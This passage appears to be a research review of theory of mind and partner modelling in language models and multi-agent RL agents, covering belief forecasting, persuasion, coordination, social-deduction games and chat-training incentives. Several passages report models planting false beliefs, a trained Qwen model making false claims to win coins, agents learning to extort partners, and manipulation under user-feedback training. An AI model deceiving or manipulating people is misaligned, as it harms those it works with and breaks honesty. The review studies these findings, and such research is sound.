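Xie and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on records of past games labelled with the best move for each round. Over 50 rounds against ToM2 opponents, its average score as seeker was +2.3, up from −13.5 before training. Its average as hider was still negative, at −1.2, but had been −14.4. The improvement didn't carry over fully to a new opponent, GPT-5.4, against which the trained model scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider.

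A version trained to write out a few steps before its move also played better, but its reports of the opponent's beliefs remained less accurate than always giving the same guess. The training had rewarded good moves, which the model could learn to make without learning what the opponent believed.

Training directly on the opponent's probabilities worked better, but only under favourable conditions. When the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings, the forecasting error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. When the researchers removed this description in a later test, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving the description out of half the training examples reduced the error on prompts that lacked it by about a third, compared with training that always included it. Forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 opponents but got worse for ToM0 opponents.

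Models trained with reinforcement learning had a similar weakness. One learned to score more than 30 points per match against a simple opponent that repeats or switches its move depending on the last outcome, but it scored about zero against ToM2. Another training run rewarded accurate probabilities and consistent steps. The model learned to act on its predictions, and its stated predictions, best replies and final moves agreed more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were still worse than always answering 50%.

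### From a belief to what someone will do

Outside games, a person's belief often matters because of what the person will do next. Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, rewrote stories from ToMi to test this. In one, Owen leaves before Nathan moves a suit from the cupboard to a basket, and both plan to use the suit soon. They asked which of the two men the model would help by telling him where the suit is, instead of asking where Owen will look. The answer is Owen, because he doesn't know the suit was moved, and people overwhelmingly agreed on such answers.

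GPT-4 answered 93% of the original belief questions correctly but only 50% of the new ones, where guessing would have scored 26%. Its score rose sharply when the researchers added the missing inference, that Owen would look in the cupboard. GPT-4 could make this kind of inference when a question asked for it, but often didn't when the question didn't indicate which inference was relevant.

The same weakness appears in more recent models. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and checked by people. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it to the supermarket till. Each story has three questions, each with two possible answers. For this story, they ask whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she pays, whether that is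 reasonable.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the lowest scores mean models consistently preferred the wrong answer, treating Mary as if she had read the story.

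Asking GPT-4o to think step by step helped, but not enough. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would call animal control, since helping Emily would risk a bite. Its reasoning never addressed whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

The researchers got better results by putting the model's own answer about the character's knowledge into the prompt than by instructing it to consider everyone's mental state. With its own answer in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o improved to 83% on behaviour but only to 42% on judgement. The general instruction barely changed GPT-4o's scores.

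The judgement question is weaker evidence than the behaviour question, because "reasonable" is ambiguous. It can mean that Mary's choice made sense given what she knew, or that buying mouldy crisps is sensible. A model that interprets it the second way may still have represented her belief correctly. The behaviour questions don't have this ambiguity, and GPT-5 got more than a third of them wrong.

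These errors contrast with GPT-5's nearly perfect answers about where a mistaken character would look for an object, probably because those questions resemble standard false-belief tests, which hints that beliefs matter. Gu and colleagues left out phrases such as "she didn't notice" that would give the same hint. Someone asking a chatbot for advice is unlikely to provide such hints, so the lower scores may be closer to how these models behave in use. Accuracy also varied by topic. Models predicted behaviour well in stories about healthcare products, perhaps because safety training makes their answers about health more cautious.

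### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can plan to change what someone believes. In its game, a persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose a particular one of three proposals. The target knows only some of the facts about the proposals. The persuader knows all the facts and can't lie, but can decide which ones to reveal.

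In one round, the persuader wants proposal A, while the target initially prefers C. The target dislikes fast development, so revealing that A would slow development and C would speed it up makes the target switch to A. But B would also slow development, and it would increase public trust, which the target likes. If the persuader reveals this too, the target chooses B.

The target was a program that believed everything it was told and answered honestly when asked what it knew or wanted. In one condition, the persuader could see from the start what the target knew and wanted. The reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of these games, compared with 22% for people. In the other, the persuader had to ask. People won 29%, 11 points more than o1-preview, which didn't do reliably better than chance.

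o1-preview lost mainly because it talked before asking. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, while people's revealed 0.5. Revealing too much can make the game unwinnable, since the target will then settle on its own favourite. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%.

Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal model of other minds that language models lack, but their further tests make this claim seem too strong. When o1-preview first saw one well-played game, it won 60% of the time. When it had to choose on each turn between revealing a fact and asking a question, it won 80% of the time, although each of these tests had only 20 games. The model could apparently plan around a target's beliefs once it had them, but it seldom asked about them unprompted. This resembles the way chatbots answer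 users without first clarifying what those users want.

The human results are also hard to interpret. People did no better when they were shown the target's mental state than when they weren't, and the researchers suspect that many had trouble understanding the instructions. The study is therefore better evidence of what makes o1-preview succeed or fail than of how it compares with a capable person.

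### Creating beliefs through action

A planner can also change people's beliefs without saying anything, by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual false-belief test by asking the model to create a belief in someone else. For example, the model may have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is in the lobby. It can move people and objects between rooms, so one solution is to put Liam and Ava in the break room, send Liam away, and then move Ava to the lobby.

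Their 600 tasks combined up to three such goals and included beliefs about other people's beliefs. GPT-5 completed about 80% and was the only model to do better than people. Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story that achieved the goal and answered questions about what everyone believed. For the 440 tasks that included a false belief, the results were:

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
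|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

GPT-5 ranked last of these four models on the questions, but it achieved the goal in 74 of the 102 tasks for which it had got at least one question wrong. The researchers suggest that training models as agents may make them better at problems that call for action.

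These tasks don't require the model to discover anyone's beliefs, which was the hardest part of the persuasion game for o1-preview. The model directs every event, so it already has the information about what each character has seen. The characters also go wherever it sends them without questioning its reasons. GPT-5's success is good evidence that it can plan with beliefs it infers from known events, much as GPT-5.4 played well when it had the opponent's true belief.

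The human baseline comes from only 40 people, who each attempted 15 tasks after passing two simple ones. They used a drag-and-drop display instead of text. Their results varied less across settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than GPT-5's did, which suggests that GPT-5's method depends more on the wording of the story.

People and models were both better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues see this as encouraging for safety, because deception may be harder than honest help. But they note that the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other models. Creating a false belief takes more steps because the planner has to hide something, and a more capable planner would probably overcome this difficulty without becoming any more honest.

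### Coordinating without communication

In the games so far, the player tries to outwit or influence someone. Players who share a goal also need to consider what their partner knows. A *Schelling point* is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the other to choose it, such as the clock at the main station as a place to meet.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, built a word game on this idea. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". Both players are aware of who knows whose profession, and the word the researchers expect them to choose depends on who knows what.

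| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both of them |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | Scalpel | The surgeon can rely only on being a surgeon, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. It did poorly when neither player knew the other's profession, unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. The other 13 models were smaller, and most of them matched on the expected word in only 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more. Two players choosing at random would match on it in about 6% of games.

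When neither player knew the other's profession, the models' usual mistake was to choose the word that suited their own, as if the tailor's partner would also think of fabric. In their written reasoning, models often ignored or misreported what the partner knew. In other cases, they described the partner's knowledge correctly and still chose badly, another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

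There are reasons to be careful with these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, so its own associations may have helped it find the expected words. Each model also played only with copies of itself, so it could succeed by working out what it would choose itself in the partner's position. A person might associate the words differently, and nobody has yet tested people on the game. The expected answers are also debatable. A tailor who knows nothing about the other player might reasonably pick "bicycle" as the odd one out, but could also pick "stitches", which many people would connect with the other words. Failing to choose "bicycle" is therefore weaker evidence of a missing partner model than choosing "fabric" after being told that the partner is a surgeon who doesn't know about the tailor.

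## How partner models form when agents are trained together

Most of the players in these games were finished chat models, and outsiders know little about how they were trained. To find out what produces a partner model, researchers can train an agent themselves and control which other agents it encounters. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an agent's reward depends partly on what other agents do. The designer can build in a partner model by adding a component that learns to predict the other agents, or train an ordinary network on the reward alone and look for a partner model afterwards.

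### Building a partner model in

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a network called ToMnet that watches other agents move around a grid and predicts what they will do. It has three parts. The *character net*, *f*, turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The *mental state net*, *g*, does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode:

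**e**_character = Σ *f*(past episode)

**e**_mental = *g*(current episode so far, **e**_character)

The *prediction net* combines both lists with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next move. The network's weights store what all the agents in training had in common, while the two lists store what is particular to the agent it is watching. The lists are therefore a partner model in the sense used here, although ToMnet only observes the agent and never interacts with it.

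In a simple test, each agent had its own fixed probabilities of moving in each direction. After seeing a few moves, ToMnet predicted the next one about as well as Bayes' rule allows. In a grid version of the Sally–Anne test, it also learned to predict agents that had a limited view and acted on false beliefs.

*ToMCAT* (2025) extends this design to teams, with one model that predicts several kinds of teammate. According to *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), most built-in partner models only work for the task they were learned on. The paper proposes modelling what a partner can do, so that the model remains useful when the same two agents start a different task.

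ToMnet shows that a network can learn to model others when it is trained specifically to do so. It does not establish whether a network would also learn this if it were trained only to succeed at a shared task.

### Soup and nothing else

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied partner modelling in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and make as much soup as they can by preparing ingredients and serving soup. The agent's partners were fixed programs that differed in how long they had to wait between actions on each of these two subtasks. One partner might act at nearly every step when serving but only every ninth step when preparing. The agent couldn't see these waiting times, but it could choose its partner's subtask at every step.

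The agent was a small recurrent network, which carries a hidden state (here 128 numbers) from each step to the next and so can remember what it has seen. Training looked for the policy *π*, the rule for choosing actions, that maximizes

*J*(*π*) = Σ *p*(*z*) · E[ Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*ₜ | *π*, *z* ]

The first sum runs over the possible partners *z*, each weighted by the probability *p*(*z*) of meeting it. The second runs over the steps of an episode, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *γ*, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The agent's goal is to deliver as much soup as possible on average over all the partners it might meet. Early in training it was also rewarded for putting onions in the pot and for cooking them, but it was never rewarded for knowing who its partner was.

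The researchers compared this agent with three others, each of which lacked one feature.

| Agent | Memory | Varied partners in training | Sets the partner's subtask | Partner's speed readable from hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best |
| One partner | Yes | No | Yes | Less well |
| No influence | Yes | Yes | No | Worst |
| No memory | No | Yes | Yes | Not probed |

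With new partners, the full version delivered more soup than either the agent without memory or the agent trained with a single partner. Its partners also spent more of their time on the subtask they did faster, so the agent was assigning work to suit them.

To look for a partner model, Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded hidden states from episodes with 46 partners in five kitchens. They trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each subtask from the average hidden state up to a given moment. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as expected, since the agent had not yet seen its partner act. The probes became more accurate as the episode went on.

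The most important result is that the hidden states of the agent with no influence contained much less information about its partners' speeds, even though it had a memory and had trained with the full range of partners. They contained less than even those of the agent that had trained with only one partner. The researchers switched the partner to the other subtask halfway through so that the agent without influence could observe both speeds.

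This is probably because an agent that can't assign work gains little from knowing its partner's speed. It can check whether the pot is full and act on that, without remembering how long the partner took to fill it. Similarly, when the researchers made the agent itself faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner.

The comparison has a weakness, however, because a recurrent network retains traces of recent events whether or not it needs them. This is probably why the agent trained with one partner scored as well as it did. Those events include the agent's own choice of subtask for its partner. If the agent keeps telling a fast server to serve, a probe can infer the partner's strength from the traces of those orders. This may account for some of the gap between the agents with and without influence. But an agent can only give good orders if it has picked up the partner's speeds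 in some form, so this would not invalidate the result.

### New partners and blind cooks

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to the other subtask. The agent's hidden states also shifted towards those from episodes with only the new kind of partner. Training had included such switches at unpredictable times, so the result shows that this agent had learned to revise its partner model, but not that every agent with a partner model would do so.

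In a third experiment, "blind" agents never saw their partner and received information only about their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. The partners only prepared ingredients and varied in how often they acted at random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory.

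Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge even in blind agents, but their evidence for this is behavioural and could have a simpler explanation. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), an agent trained with a whole population of partners tends to learn one fixed strategy that is acceptable with all of them. A blind cook that had often worked with erratic partners might have learned to do most of the work itself whoever it was with, and that strategy alone could outperform a cook that had learned to rely on one partner. If the blind agents did track their partners' competence, the condition about influence would be too strict, because these agents had no subtasks to assign. It might be enough for an agent's best action to depend on what its partner can do.

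All three experiments have other limits. They used one game, and the traits were speeds and error rates, which are much simpler than beliefs. For the experiments with sighted agents, the researchers trained each kind of agent five times per kitchen and kept the best, so the results don't show how reliably partner models form. They tested the probes on new episodes, but with partners the probes had already been trained on. They also didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the agent's orders would change. They suggest doing this by transplanting a hidden state from one episode into another. If an agent given the hidden state from an episode with a fast server then told a slow server to serve, this would show that it uses the information.

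### Inferring a strategy during the game

Some of a partner's traits, such as a cook's speed, stay the same whatever the agent does, but a partner's behaviour may also depend on how the agent treats it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that infer a stable tendency from those that infer how the other player learns or what hidden information it has.

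In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 1 point per round if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple programs. Each program had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

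The agents were not told whom they were playing, although the best strategy depends on it. Against a program that always cooperates, an agent can earn 200 points by defecting every time. Against one that cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move, constant defection earns 2 points in total and constant cooperation earns 100. Both programs start by cooperating, so the agent has to work out which one it is playing against during the game.

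Agents trained against the programs learned to move towards the best response to a particular program within a single game, while their weights stayed fixed. Agents trained on the mixture of programs and other learners also came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if the researchers removed the programs from training or told each agent at the start who its opponent was.

Weis and colleagues explain why extra information made cooperation collapse by training the agents in stages. An agent that adapts during a game can be manipulated, and a new agent trained against it learned to *extort* it, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the points. When two extorting agents met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and further training strengthened this effect. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to learn from the opponent's moves,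 so the opponent can't influence it this way.

The researchers used two training methods. In one, the network learned to predict the next move, observation and reward, then simulated 15 rounds ahead to choose a move. Since the observations include the opponent's moves, this method partly builds in a partner model. The other method trained on reward alone and also led to cooperation in the mixed group, so cooperation there did not require explicit training in prediction. This second method was less stable in the staged experiment, where some pairs of extorting agents went back to defecting.

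This is good evidence of adaptation, because the researchers varied the opponent and kept the game the same. They did not probe the agents' hidden states, so it is unclear what the agents represented about an opponent. The networks were about as small as those of the Overcooked cooks, and the researchers' suggestion that the method will scale to language models is still a prediction.

### Language models trained to win

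Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on similar dilemmas by having them play against themselves. With standard reinforcement learning, models from several families became greedy in every game. In one game, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages to work out these values, and then each proposes how many coins to take. The trained models described their hands honestly and then tried to take all the coins.

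The researchers got better results by changing the training signal. Standard training reinforces a move according to its *advantage*, *A*, which is how much better things went than expected. Their method, Advantage Alignment, adds a term that involves the other player:

*A*₁(*t*) + *βγ* · *A*₂(*t*) · Σ *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ *A*₁(*k*)

Here *A*₁ is the player's own advantage, *A*₂ is the other player's, *β* sets the strength of the new term, and the sum covers earlier rounds *k*. Training reinforces moves that also help the other player if those earlier rounds went well for the player, and discourages such moves if they went badly. In most of the eight runs, this produced models that cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors, but in two runs the models still became greedy.

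Piche and colleagues measured payoffs and moves, which are weak evidence of partner inference in this case. A player can reward cooperation and punish defection just by reacting to the other player's last move, without knowing anything else about who that player is or what they intend. The evidence is similarly weak for a small Qwen model that they trained against a fixed copy of the larger gpt-oss-120b. The Qwen model learned to make false claims, for example that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more coins, and gpt-oss-120b accepted them. This trick exploits a weakness of gpt-oss-120b, but the Qwen model trained against no other opponent and may have learned to use the trick on everyone.

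Their results on diversity are mixed. Playing against stored earlier versions of itself kept the model from turning greedy in one of three games but made little difference in the other two. Without the extra term, the stored versions didn't help at all. Weis and colleagues didn't need such a term. Earlier versions of one model may be too alike, whereas random programs call for very different responses.

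Other studies that train language models in games also mostly measure success:

- *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained models to steer how an opponent learns, and judged them by the payoffs that resulted.
- *SPIRAL* (2025) used self-play in zero-sum games to improve general reasoning. Self-play worked, while training against a fixed opponent failed.
- *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) varied the strength of the training opponent, from random moves to a strong search program, and compared win rates.
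- *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer against a language-model seller. The buyer went through a period of deadlock before it learned to persuade over several turns.

A model could achieve any of these results with a partner model or with a strong general strategy.

### Rewarding the inference itself

In social-deduction games, some players have secret roles and the others have to work out who they are. Because there is a right answer, researchers can score a player's inference separately from the game's result.

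In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a version of the game Among Us, in which four crewmates try to complete tasks and vote out an imposter who is killing them. They first trained a small language model to identify the imposter, then continued with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded winning. The model quickly lost this ability and voted for every player with equal probability. Winning is a poor measure of whether a crewmate voted correctly, because the result also depends on what the other players do.

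The researchers restored the ability by adding a penalty at each point where a crewmate had to name a suspect:

loss = −log *π*(*q* | *τ*)

Here *q* is the real imposter and *τ* is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. The loss is small when the model gives the imposter a high probability. The model also received a reward for messages that made other crewmates more confident in the right answer. It won twice as often as the model trained without these additions, and most of the improvement came from the loss, not the message reward.

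A team can win without inferring anything from what others say, as one of Sarkar and colleagues' failed runs shows. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped speaking in discussions. Only the imposter still talked, so the crewmates voted out whoever spoke. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail if the imposter knew the convention or if a crewmate didn't. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed, so that the others always had a partner who did not share their habits.

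Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found much the same with newer models and more games. Rewarding only wins gave unstable results. In Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the wolves among them, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and fell back to 0.38. Rewarding correct inferences about roles worked better. Qwen2.5-7B improved from about 55% to 78% at identifying which side players were on in Avalon, another game of this kind, and from 46% to 65% at identifying the wolves. Three other models also improved in both games. (A fifth curve for Avalon is a placeholder for an unfinished run.)

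The exception was the Assassin in Avalon, whose side can still win at the end if the Assassin correctly names the player who is secretly Merlin. Models that always played this role improved steadily when rewarded only for winning, while those in three other roles did not. The trained Assassin said little during the game and concentrated on the final guess. This fits the Overcooked result, since the reward favoured information about another player only where the agent's own decision depended on it.

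Zhang and colleagues then trained one model to play all the villagers, with rewards for identifying roles and influencing votes. It won 72% to 96% of games against wolves played by nine other models. But its F₁ score for identifying roles was only 0.52 to 0.64, and during training its win rate kept rising even after its role inference had stopped improving. Some of its success may come from coordination among identical teammates. Villagers who share a model might also recognise each other by their style, which would be easier when different models play the wolves. The study doesn't report games in which the trained model had unfamiliar teammates, the kind of partner that Sarkar and colleagues' fixed crewmate was meant to provide.

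### From a stated belief to a move

Training a model to state correct beliefs about a partner doesn't ensure that it acts on them. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters learned from a larger system to report how likely each of six possible orders of priorities was for the other negotiator. The Brier score averages the squared error of these probabilities. Giving all six orders the same probability would score

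(1/6) · [(5/6)² + 5 · (1/6)²] = 5/36 ≈ 0.139

The trained model scored 0.114 (lower is better), so it had learned something about its counterpart, but not much. Its reported beliefs also had only a weak effect on what it did next. Negotiators without such training can also make little use of what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), they often had a good idea of the other side's preferences well before the negotiation ended, but the final price depended mostly on the first price proposed.

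Xie and colleagues tested whether written beliefs affect actions in one of their hide-and-seek models, which they had trained with reinforcement learning to write out beliefs before moving. They replaced the written beliefs with either the opponent's true beliefs or shuffled ones. The final move differed between the two versions in 10.3% of decisions, so the content of the beliefs did affect the model's moves. But the true beliefs did not clearly help it predict the opponent.

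## What chat training rewards and what it leaves out

Agents trained together in games learned most about their partners when that information affected their reward. A chat assistant goes through several kinds of training, and some give it a much stronger incentive to model its user than others.

### Pretraining rewards predicting every speaker

In pretraining, a model lowers its loss by giving a high probability to each token *x* that actually comes next:

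loss = −Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The pretraining loss includes every token, whoever wrote it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that this leads models to infer, at least roughly and some of the time, what a text's author believes and wants, because the next words depend on those beliefs and wants.

Andreas demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, others believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and doesn't state that author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. A linear probe on its hidden state at the fifth token could identify the type of author in new articles with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state for the first type of author,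 89% of what it generated fitted that type's beliefs.

Andreas is concerned with text in general, but the argument also applies to dialogue, where two authors take turns. Suppose the training data contain a forum thread in which a baker complains about a pale loaf and an expert replies with a question about the oven dial. Representing the baker's mistake helps a model predict the baker's messages, and representing what the expert thinks the baker has misunderstood helps it predict the expert's question.

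The incentive is weak, however, because a model can predict much of any message from its grammar and topic alone. The model's predictions also don't change what either speaker writes, so although it can learn how people respond to a good question, training doesn't reward it for asking one.

### Supervised training usually leaves out the user's words

In supervised chat training, developers typically add a mask, *m*, to the same loss:

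loss = −Σ *m*ₜ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The loss mask is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for everything else, so training doesn't reward the model for predicting what the user writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons: predicting prompts wastes training signal and can cause the model to memorize them.

Recent published recipes follow this practice. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on only the assistant's reasoning and final answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model. The version that answers directly learned from every assistant turn in a conversation, while the version that reasons first learned from one assistant turn at a time, with earlier turns only as context. An exception is *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a small Turkish chat model whose training gave prompt tokens a weight of 0.2 instead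 of 0. The developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish such details.

Although the mask excludes the user's messages from the loss, the model still reads them before predicting the answer. If an example answer asks a confused baker which temperature scale the oven uses, the model can predict that answer better by detecting the confusion. Supervised training can therefore teach a model to use information about the user, but only to the extent that the people or models that wrote the example answers used it.

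### Rewards for a single answer

In the most common kinds of reinforcement learning, the episode ends when the assistant answers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup as fully specified tasks with an automatic check and "no human in the loop". A maths problem has the same answer whoever asks it, so the model can't improve its score by working out what a particular user knows.

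Human raters differ in their knowledge and tastes, but the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. The main exception is when raters chat with the model themselves, since their messages reveal something about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that without such information, the model can only learn what works on average. This may be one source of the default user that Holmov and colleagues found in models' hidden states, though pretraining could produce one too.

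Rewards for single answers can also discourage clarifying questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that splits a text file into words, without specifying the details. One reply guessed the details and gave complete code that turned out to be wrong for this user. Another first asked about the user's preferences. A language model that judged helpfulness preferred the first reply. An automatic test gave both replies zero, because the second contained no code yet.

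### How far the comparison with games holds

In the Overcooked experiment, cooks retained more about their partners when they could direct their partners' work. Shekkizhar and colleagues cite this result as a reason to study partner models in chatbots. Together with the other games, the experiment suggests four conditions that favour partner models. Chat training meets these conditions to different degrees at different stages.

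| Training | Varied partners | Influence over the partner | Memory within the episode | Reward depends on the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through prediction |
| Supervised chat training | Yes | No | Yes | Only where example answers suit the user |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | Varied requests | No | Yes, but only of the prompt | Rarely |
| Reinforcement learning over several turns | Depends on the simulator | Yes | Yes | Usually |
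| Training on users' feedback | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

The comparison is most useful for predicting which requests a partner model should help with. Mon-Williams and colleagues chose a game in which the best action depends on the partner. Helping someone write a speech is similar, because a good draft depends on what the speaker wants. Solving an equation doesn't require a model of the user unless they also need the solution explained.

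The comparison is also weaker because the cooks learned everything from their reward, whereas a chat model has already learned to predict speakers in pretraining. If post-training doesn't reward a partner model, the chat model may still have one but use it little, or may lose it, as Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates lost their ability to identify the imposter.

A cook had to store whatever it learned about its partner in its hidden state, but a chat model can attend to the whole conversation each time it generates a token. It has less need to keep a summary of the user, so researchers might not find one even in a model that adapts well. Nothing about the user carries over between conversations unless the software saves notes or the developer trains the model further.

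Finally, the cooks shared a reward with their partners. An assistant's reward comes from a test, a judge or a user's rating, and any of these can favour an answer that isn't good for the user.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM is a training method that makes the user's reactions count. Before scoring a reply, it simulates how the conversation might continue. If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the reply, *f* a possible continuation and *g* the user's goal, the reward for the reply is

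MR(*m* | *h*, *g*) = E[ *R*(*h*, *m*, *f* | *g*) ]

The expectation E is an average over simulated continuations, and *R* scores the whole conversation:

*R* = task success − min(*λ* · tokens, 1) + interactivity

The middle term penalizes long conversations, and *λ* sets how quickly the penalty grows. Another language model rates interactivity. A question can now earn a high reward, because the user's answer may lead to a better result later. In the text-splitting example, this reward strongly favoured the reply that asked a question first.

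Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, with GPT-4o mini simulating the user. They compared it with the original model, both with and without an instruction to ask questions. The table shows the version that continued to learn from new simulated conversations during training.

| Measure | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the document the user wanted (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
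| Code passing its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when editing documents (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The large gain in interactivity is the least surprising, since the training rewarded it directly. A comparison on the document task tests the central idea better. Versions trained with the same kinds of reward but without simulated future turns did worse than versions trained with simulated turns.

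The researchers also had 201 people each write a document with one of the assistants. CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%. Some participants praised its questions for making them think of new things, but one complained of having to repeat information, which suggests that CollabLLM didn't always keep track of what users had told it.

Wu and colleagues tested whether CollabLLM had learned when to ask for clarification or just to ask more often, using ambiguous and unambiguous questions from outside its training. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the unambiguous ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the original Llama and 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. CollabLLM's gap is the largest in percentage points, so it did learn something about when clarification is needed. But GPT-4o was more selective when it did ask,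 and much of CollabLLM's improvement came from asking more often whether or not the question was ambiguous.

### Does this training help a model predict its user?

Shekkizhar and colleagues applied the CollabLLM recipe to the small model Qwen3.5-2B and measured how its genuine follow-up rate changed. They turned 200 hard maths problems into about 5,000 multi-turn examples, then trained one copy by supervised learning and another by reinforcement learning. Neither copy was trained on user messages.

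| Version | GSM8K accuracy | Follow-ups, IFBench | Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond | Follow-ups, HealthBench | Follow-ups, Coval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% | 19.4% |
| Supervised | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 45.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% | 29.0% |

Supervised training greatly increased follow-ups but made the model much worse at school maths. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this decline to forgetting or to overfitting on the small set of examples. Reinforcement learning increased follow-ups by less but did not reduce accuracy.

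The mask alone doesn't explain why chat models write such poor user messages, since the supervised version improved with the mask in place. It is less clear what the training taught. On IFBench and GPQA Diamond, the model reacts to its own answer. If training made those answers more likely to end with a question, a sensible follow-up would be easier to write even if the model had learned nothing about users. HealthBench and Coval avoid this problem because the assistant's answers come from existing conversations. Supervised training still raised the rates by about 18 points on HealthBench and 26 on Coval, compared with 47 on IFBench and 44 on GPQA Diamond.

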